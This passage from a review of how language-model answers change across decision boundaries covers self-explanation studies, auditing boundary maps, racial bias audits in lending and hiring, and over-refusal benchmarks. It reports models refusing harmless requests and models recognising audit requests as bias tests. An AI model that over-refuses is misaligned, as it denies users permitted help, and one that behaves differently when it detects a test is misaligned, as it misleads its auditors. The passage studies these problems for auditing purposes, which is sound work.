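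| Dataset | Validity, unconstrained | Excess distance | Validity, minimal | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

Under the unconstrained prompt, which only asked the models to edit an input so that their answer changed, they nearly always succeeded, but on two of the datasets they overshot by more than a third of the maximum distance. The minimal prompt asked for the smallest edit that would change the answer, and most of the resulting edits left it unchanged. For OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, the share of edits that changed the answer fell from 100 per cent on every dataset under the unconstrained prompt to 50 per cent on income, 40 per cent on house prices and 32 per cent on heart disease under the minimal one. The models found the smallest edit that would change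 their answer in 2.9 per cent of cases with the unconstrained prompt and 14.9 per cent with the minimal one.

The small excess distances under the minimal prompt make the models look better than they are, because the averages leave out invalid edits. A tiny edit can change the answer only if the case was already close to the boundary, so the hard cases produced invalid edits and the averages come mainly from easy ones.

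Many of the unconstrained edits set features to the extremes of their range in the dataset. In 46 per cent of the cases where o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such an edit succeeds even if the model cannot locate the boundary.

The trade-off persisted at a temperature of 1 and, for Llama 3.3 70B, across 20 rewordings of each prompt. It also appeared with three other measures of distance. Mayne and colleagues say they tested these on house prices, but the Gower figures they give for comparison are the model's income results, so it is unclear which dataset they used.

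### Did the models try to predict themselves?

A model must be able to compare distances to find the smallest valid edit. The researchers tested this separately by showing each model a house and four alternatives and asking which alternative was closest. Over 1,000 trials, o3 was always right and the two DeepSeek models were right about 99 per cent of the time. The other four models scored between 58 and 72 per cent. Poor arithmetic may have hindered those four, but it can't explain why o3's edits failed.

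A model must also predict how it would answer the edited case. Mayne and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its final answer) from DeepSeek-R1 70B on the house-price task. The model compared candidate edits and calculated their distances, but it didn't explicitly predict its own answer in any of the 30 traces. It often wrote about the boundary as if it belonged to another model that it couldn't inspect. For the 8,000-square-foot house, it reasoned in generalities, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price.

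The researchers then gave the model a six-step plan for predicting its own behaviour. The model had to propose an edit, imagine seeing the edited house in a new conversation, and predict its answer. It then had to move the edit further from the original house if it predicted the same answer and closer if it predicted a different one. After trying at least five candidates, it had to choose the nearest one that it predicted would change its answer. The model followed the plan, but validity rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent, about 30 more houses out of 1,600, and the excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033. The researchers noticed many wrong predictions but did not count them.

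### Edits that work on film reviews

Results on ordinary text look much better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to classify film reviews and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then asked for a minimal edit that would change the label, and had the edited text classified again. With the basic prompt, edits by the largest model in each family changed the label in 82 to 94 per cent of cases, while those by the smallest Llama model changed it in 3 per cent of cases on film reviews. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

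This doesn't contradict the trade-off, because Kalyvas and colleagues could measure only how close an edit was to the original text, not how close it was to the smallest edit that works. The largest Qwen model's edits to film reviews averaged an edit distance of about 22 per cent of the text's length, and smaller edits might have been enough.

The task also requires less self-knowledge. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" moves a review well into the positive region of almost any competent classifier, so a model can succeed by using general knowledge of how praise is worded. General knowledge is also enough to infer that a smaller house is cheaper, but not to find the area at which the model's own answer will change.

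In another version of the prompt, the model first listed the words that had decided its answer and then changed only those. Its edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as evidence, but they didn't change the label more consistently. An edit that looks like a better explanation may therefore not be a better guide to the model's boundary.

### Predicting behaviour without finding a boundary

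Other studies ask models to predict their own answers to prompts that researchers chose. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) describes work in which Binder and colleagues gave models extra training to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character. The models predicted these features better than other models trained on the same facts. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) asks a model for the first, second or third word of its answer, or for the conclusion it will reach after reasoning about an ethical dilemma.

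Each of these tasks needs one prediction, while finding a boundary needs a series of them. If a model could predict its own answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete a four-step halving search without a wrong prediction only about 66 per cent of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because the search concentrates on cases near the boundary, where the answer is hardest to predict.

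The most favourable results come from a later study with the same first author. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps others predict what it will do. Each of 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, classified a case and explained its answer. Five models then predicted its answer to a similar case, usually one that differed in at most two features, both with and without the explanation. The researchers calculated

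gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. They were 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with a model's own explanations than with those of other models that had given the same answer. But in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, the explanation was so misleading that all five predictions were wrong. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

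An explanation can be useful without locating the boundary. "The house is very large" helps a reader guess that a smaller house is more likely to get the other answer, but not how much smaller it must be. In the 2026 study, the researchers supplied the second case, so no model had to find where its answer changed. Both results can be right, because models can often name features that matter to their answers without being able to give the values at which those answers change.

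Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about broader tendencies. They measured, for instance, how often each of 12 models abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and how this varies by subject. They asked the models to predict these rates. Predictions from a general description had an average correlation of 0.04 with actual behaviour. Showing a model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but the correlation was higher when the same model was asked about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28) and when the other models' predictions about themselves were averaged (0.35). Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no detectable advantage in knowing their own tendencies.

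Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, came closest to asking models about a boundary. They looked for odd behaviour in realistic conversations and tested which edits to the prompt removed it. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated the output range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained two Qwen models to say whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, even on a type of prompt that the training hadn't covered, and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, an outside observer given the same conversations.

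The improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. In a separate test, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. However, the small advantage for a model's own explanations in the 2026 study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues is some evidence for introspection, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access to a model's own states as mixed.

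### Which explanation fits the failed edits?

The reasoning traces suggest that models treat the request as a question about houses rather than about themselves. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's results, in which models' predictions about themselves were no more accurate than their predictions about AI systems in general. But misreading the request can't fully explain the failures, because a model also answers a question about houses when it classifies one. If it used the same idea of prices to classify and to edit, its edits would be accurate even if it never considered its own behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 70B also failed on most houses when the six-step plan explicitly told it to predict its own answers, so the predictions were inaccurate, at least for that model and dataset.

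A second possibility is that the model's answer changes from one conversation to the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations should allow for this, because a model can give different outputs to the same input. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B classify the income cases again under 50 rewordings of the question, at a temperature of 1. Of the edits that originally failed, 91.4 per cent failed under all 50. Counting an edit as valid if it succeeded under any one rewording would raise validity only from 15.2 to about 22.5 per cent.

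All 50 rewordings were for new conversations, though, so they don't show how the model would have classified the edited case in the conversation where it wrote the edit. That conversation includes the original case, the first answer and the request for a change, all of which could move the boundary. If the model would have given the intended answer there, its edit was wrong only for new conversations. Asking for a classification straight after the edit would test this, but the model might be biased towards the answer it had just been told to produce.

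An irregular boundary could also make small edits fail. If the regions were as fragmented as those in the 2024 grid maps, even a good predictor would struggle to say what a small change would do. Such fragmentation is unlikely for Llama 3.3 70B on the income cases, where the answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary. For house prices and heart disease, the researchers have complete maps but don't report how many separate regions there are. Counting them would also help interpret the excess distances, because a single stray answer next to the original case would count as the minimal counterfactual, and an edit that reached the main boundary would then look excessive.

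The remaining explanation is that standard training does little to teach models where their answers change. As Mayne and colleagues point out, it rewards knowledge of the world, not accurate predictions of what the model itself would say in another conversation. The gains that Karvonen and colleagues achieved with further training support this explanation, but such training can change the behaviour that the model is learning to describe. Blandfort and Pawar found that models trained on records of their own behaviour partly described their behaviour from before the training. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, that a trained model's predictions can follow the change and match its current behaviour better than the old behaviour on which the training data were based. Neither study asks a model to find the smallest edit that would change its answer, so whether training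 can also fix the trade-off is untested.

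## What can boundary maps tell someone who audits a model?

An auditor checks a model's behaviour on behalf of someone who relies on it, such as a regulator, a bank or the developer. Liang and colleagues offer their maps of the decision potential as an auditing tool and demonstrate them on safety training and on the removal of unwanted knowledge. Both demonstrations rely on pictures that are hard to interpret. Studies of loans, job applications and refusals rarely mention decision boundaries, but they often give better evidence of where a model's answer changes because they compare a few clearly defined classes.

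### Before and after safety training

Alignment here means further training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Liang and colleagues compared models of 7 to 8 billion weights before and after alignment. They gave the models harmful requests from AdvBench and used K-DPS to estimate the potential from 2,500 sampled answers per request. The aligned models had lower, flatter surfaces. The researchers conclude that alignment reduces high confidence in harmful answers and creates broad low areas that "strongly favor refusal".

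The heights alone don't support this, because a low potential only means that the two most probable answers nearly tie. Four invented prompts show the problem:

| Prompt | Two most probable answers | Potential | Total for refusing | Total for complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal 0.30, refusal 0.29 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Refusal 0.30, harmful answer 0.29 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Refusal 0.95, refusal 0.01 | 20.7 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
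| 4 | Harmful answer 0.95, harmful answer 0.01 | 20.7 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Prompts 1 and 2 have the same low potential, but the model nearly always refuses prompt 1 and complies with prompt 2 more than half the time. Prompts 3 and 4 have the same high potential but opposite outcomes. The surface would be high if a model had learned a single fixed refusal and low if it had learned many polite refusals.

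Grouping the sampled answers by meaning would show which case applies. With 2,500 answers per prompt, the share that refuse has a margin of error of at most 2 percentage points. The gap ln(P(refuse) / P(comply)) is positive when the model is more likely to refuse than to comply. It is 3.9 nats for prompt 1 and −0.2 for prompt 2, so prompt 1 is on the refusing side of the boundary and prompt 2 is on the complying side. Mapping this gap before and after alignment would show whether prompts had moved to the refusing side.

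The existing samples might miss rare harmful answers, though, because top-p sampling at 0.9 will usually discard a first token with probability 0.01. An auditor worried about one failure in a hundred should sample with the settings users will get.

The choice of models and prompts also limits the comparison. Llama-Guard-3 is a safety filter that labels text as safe or unsafe, so a near-tie in its output is between verdicts rather than ways of answering. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so even with a map grouped by meaning, an auditor could not distinguish a well-aligned model from one that refuses everything.

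### Removing a book from a model

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining the model from scratch. Liang and colleagues used two unlearning methods to try to make the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 forget a Harry Potter book. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make the text less probable. Negative preference optimisation treats the text as an answer to avoid, and makes smaller changes to the weights as the text becomes less probable.

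Both methods can damage unrelated knowledge, so developers often add retention training on text the model should keep. The researchers used part of Wikipedia for this, with either ordinary training or a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities. They drew 2,000 samples per prompt and found that unlearning without retention training, especially by gradient ascent, could leave the surface jagged, with high and low spikes in areas unrelated to the book. Retention training greatly reduced the damage.

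This is plausible, because nothing stops gradient ascent from disrupting the whole model. But the potential doesn't measure damage, since a ruined model that answered every prompt with the same meaningless word at a probability of 0.99 would have a high, smooth surface. The potential also doesn't show whether the model has forgotten the book, which an auditor could test more directly by asking the model questions about the book.

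### What the projection can distort

In these pictures, UMAP again positions the prompts according to their last-layer vectors, and interpolation fills in the heights between them. How jagged the surface looks depends on which prompts end up next to each other. Four prompts with potentials of 1, 2, 3 and 4 form a steady slope in that order, but a spike and a dip if UMAP places them in the order 1, 4, 2, 3. Unlearning changes the model's last-layer vectors as well as its answers, so if the researchers computed a new layout for each model, as their description suggests, some of the jaggedness could come from prompts changing places.

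They defend the pictures on the grounds that three interpolation methods give consistent structures. But all three start from the same UMAP positions, so their agreement doesn't test the projection. They also argue that the effect of alignment shows in the height of the surface, which the projection doesn't affect. The projection doesn't change how low the points are, but it does affect how smooth the surface between them looks.

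The sizes and relative positions of clusters in UMAP and t-SNE pictures need not match the original data, according to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025). *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) compared layouts of resampled data and found that distances varied substantially more under UMAP than under t-SNE, even though the two had similar average scores for keeping true neighbours together. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) includes an example in which t-SNE shows points that are almost equally far apart as two distinct clusters. A better projection method may not solve these problems, because *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) argues that it often takes many dimensions to show correctly which points are neighbours and which are not.

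An auditor can measure jaggedness without a picture by finding each prompt's nearest neighbours from the original model's full-length vectors, then averaging the difference in potential between neighbours. Using the same neighbours for every unlearned model would prevent changes in the layout from affecting the comparison. Separate averages for prompts about the book and prompts about other subjects would test whether the damage spreads. If the auditor still wants a picture, all the models should share one layout.

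### When a threshold differs between groups

Decisions about people are easier to map, because the classes are usually just yes and no, and the applications contain numbers that an auditor can vary. Suppose a bank uses a language model to approve loans. An auditor sends it applications that are identical except for a name typical of group A or group B. The log-odds of approval, ln(P(approve) / P(deny)), turn out to be

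0.02 × (score − 640) for group A, and 0.02 × (score − 655) for group B,

where "score" is the applicant's credit score. The answer changes at 640 for group A and at 655 for group B, so applicants from group B need 15 more points.

| Credit score | Approval probability, group A | Approval probability, group B | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 31.0% | 25.0% | 6.0 |
| 648 | 54.0% | 46.5% | 7.5 |
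| 700 | 76.9% | 71.1% | 5.8 |
| 800 | 96.1% | 94.8% | 1.3 |

Under greedy decoding, the two groups get different answers only at scores between 640 and 655, so an audit that tests scores of 600, 630, 660 and 690 would find no difference. Under sampling, there is some difference at every score, but near 800 it is so small that the auditor would need about 4,000 answers per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. At 648, about 700 answers per group would be enough.

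If the logits are available, the auditor can measure the gap between the groups directly. It is 0.3 nats at every score, and dividing it by the slope of 0.02 gives the 15-point shift. The division works only if the slope is the same for both groups; otherwise, the auditor has to find each crossing point separately.

### Audits of lending and hiring

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) ran a similar audit in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. They restricted Google's 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 to answering "A" for approve or "B" for deny, and recorded the difference between the two logits. The average difference was negative at low credit scores and rose steadily from a score of about 600. Neither this difference nor the approval rate varied significantly with race. The model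 approved 27.27 per cent of applications with White names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names. The name changed the decision in 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one. With so few changed decisions, the margin of error for the difference in approval rates is about 0.6 percentage points.

They also noticed that the version of Gemma without instruction tuning approved everyone, because "A" always had the higher logit. They suspect "A" scored higher because it is more common in ordinary text. As with "Foo" and "Bar", swapping the labels would show how much a preference for one label affects the decisions.

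Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite job applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of applications per model and a temperature of zero. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for applicants with White names than for those with Black names. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

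Only the pairs in which the two names get different answers contribute to these gaps. Under greedy decoding, the names in such a pair put the same application on opposite sides of the boundary. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, this happened in 3,643 pairs (15 per cent). Its gap of 3.01 points implies that about 2,180 of them favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White name. Most of the changes cancelled out in the average, although each one mattered to an individual applicant. An auditor would also have to compare pairs of names from the same racial group to find out how many of the changes are due to race.

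*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) included that kind of comparison. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after a correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.5 points against Black applicants to 0.2 in their favour.

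The null result is fairly strong for ratings and for hiring, where follow-up tests ruled out differences as large as those in an earlier study. It is weaker for small shifts in a yes-or-no threshold, because each field had only 12 basic profiles. As in the audit with four credit scores, the threshold could move within the gap between two profiles without changing any decision.

Vohra and Ravikiran also show how the audit itself can affect the result. The models always ranked the four candidates as ties when only their names differed, but also when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. When the models were asked openly what such a request was for, 89 per cent of their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. When the applications differed in quality, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest effect of race, although the difference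 was not statistically clear.

Studies that force a choice can give different results. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that when models had to pick one of two equally qualified candidates, they chose women more often than men and Black candidates more often than White ones.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest disparities. The researchers varied the race and credit score in real loan applications and found that models from three companies recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants. In conference slides, Bowen and colleagues report an approval rate 8.5 percentage points lower for Black applicants, equivalent to losing 120 points of credit score. An earlier version of the study gives the 120-point figure for OpenAI's GPT-4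 Turbo, a much older model than those Vohra and Ravikiran tested.

The size of the gap in credit-score points depends on how strongly the model responds to the score. A gap of 8.5 percentage points equals 120 points of credit score only if each point adds about 0.07 percentage points to the approval rate. In the hypothetical bank, each point near the threshold adds about 0.5 percentage points, so the same gap would equal only 17 points. An auditor should report the gap in approval rates and the slope (the change in approval rate per point) as well as the shift in credit-score points.

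Bowen and colleagues also found larger disparities among applicants with lower credit scores, but this could happen even if race had the same influence on the model's decision at every score. In the hypothetical bank, the gap in log-odds is the same at every score, but the difference in approval rates is almost six times as large at 648 as at 800. Comparing the log-odds gaps at different scores would help show whether race has more influence at lower scores.

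### The line between answering and refusing

A model over-refuses if it declines harmless requests. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) points out that a safety score that counts every polite refusal as safe can't reveal this. To find the refusal boundary, an auditor needs both harmless and harmful requests, preferably in pairs that differ only in what makes one of them harmful, such as "How do I kill the weeds in my garden?" and "How do I kill the dog in my neighbour's garden?"

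Several benchmarks work this way. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced the Exaggerated Safety Benchmark, which has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts contain alarming words but are harmless, and the researchers made some of the unsafe ones by removing or changing whatever made a prompt safe. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes TwinPrompt and SGXSTest, which also pair harmful requests with harmless ones. OR-Bench has a large set of safe prompts that models tend to refuse and a separate set of toxic prompts. The Pseudo-Harmful prompts in the LAMP study serve a similar purpose.

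As with contrast sets, an auditor should count the pairs in which the model handles both requests correctly. If it handles 90 per cent of the safe requests and 90 per cent of the unsafe ones correctly, it could get both right in anywhere from 80 to 90 per cent of pairs.

The two error rates also help an auditor tell whether training has moved the boundary or made the model better at distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones. If training shifts every prompt by 1 nat towards refusal, the model refuses more unsafe requests but also more safe ones. If both error rates fall, the model separates the requests better. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured both errors for 21 models on four benchmarks. Some models avoided harmful answers but refused more harmless requests, and others did the reverse. The conclusions varied considerably with the benchmark and with the model that judged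 the answers, so an auditor should check a sample of those judgments by hand.

Many of the published results for the newest models come from the developers' own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, says the model responded harmlessly to 98.76 per cent of requests that break Anthropic's rules, up from 97.27 per cent for Opus 4. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to compare better models, and the card for Opus 4.6 adds harder requests, both harmful and harmless. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model refused only 0.04 per cent of harmless requests that came with detailed context. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports a high harmless response rate and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

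On cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. The boundary may have moved, though these results don't rule out a change in how well the model separates the two kinds of request.

A low error rate on a fixed set of prompts doesn't show where the boundary is. If all the harmless requests in the set are far from the boundary, a model can refuse almost none of them and still refuse many borderline ones, just as decisions on loan applicants with scores near 800 reveal little about a threshold near 640. Matched pairs of requests help narrow down where the boundary lies, and testing edited versions that fall between the two requests can narrow it down further.

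Classifiers separate from the model may also block requests. Anthropic runs such classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1, and according to the model's September 2026 system card, they will stop some harmless uses. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but are still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's. A user meets a refusal when either the model or a classifier declines, so testing the model alone would put the user's boundary in the wrong place.

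### A procedure for an audit

The following steps are suitable for any decision with a few possible outcomes, such as approving a loan or refusing a request.

1. Define the classes before collecting any answers, including what counts as a partial answer or a conditional approval. Have two people sort the same sample of answers, and report how often they agree.

2. Start from realistic inputs and change one thing at a time. Include the detail that real cases would have, because it can change the result. *AgentFairBench* (2026) describes work by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions to avoid bias reduced hiring disparities in simple prompts but stopped working once the prompts had realistic context. Try more than one question format, and vary the order of any options.

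3. Search for the crossing points as in the refund example, starting with cases spread over the whole range. Check that the groups have the same mix of applications. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's tests, a racial gap of 0.32 rating points shrank to 0.01 once they compared the same applications.

4. Repeat each prompt with the settings used in practice. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates a refusal probability for each prompt from repeated answers, starting from the assumption that most prompts get nearly the same response every time. Under that assumption, ten refusals out of ten give an estimate of 95 per cent, but the true probability could plausibly be as low as 78.

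5. Add a known difference to the data and check that the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran recovered an artificial gap of 0.50 ranking places as 0.48. They recovered a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but with an interval that included zero, so their method could not reliably detect an effect that small.

6. Report the crossing points with their uncertainty. If the gap between two groups is 0.3 nats with a margin of error of 0.2, and the slope is known to be 0.02, the threshold differs by between 5 and 25 points. Count related cases together when calculating the margin. Gao and colleagues, for example, resampled whole job postings, because each posting appeared in four pairs. Correct for the number of comparisons, and state the smallest difference that the audit could have detected.

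7. Repeat the audit whenever the model, its instructions or its filters change. In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant difference. Rerunning the saved prompts nearest the old boundary is a quick way to detect a small shift. A fresh random sample is also necessary, because an update can create a new boundary in a part of the range where the old model always gave the same answer.
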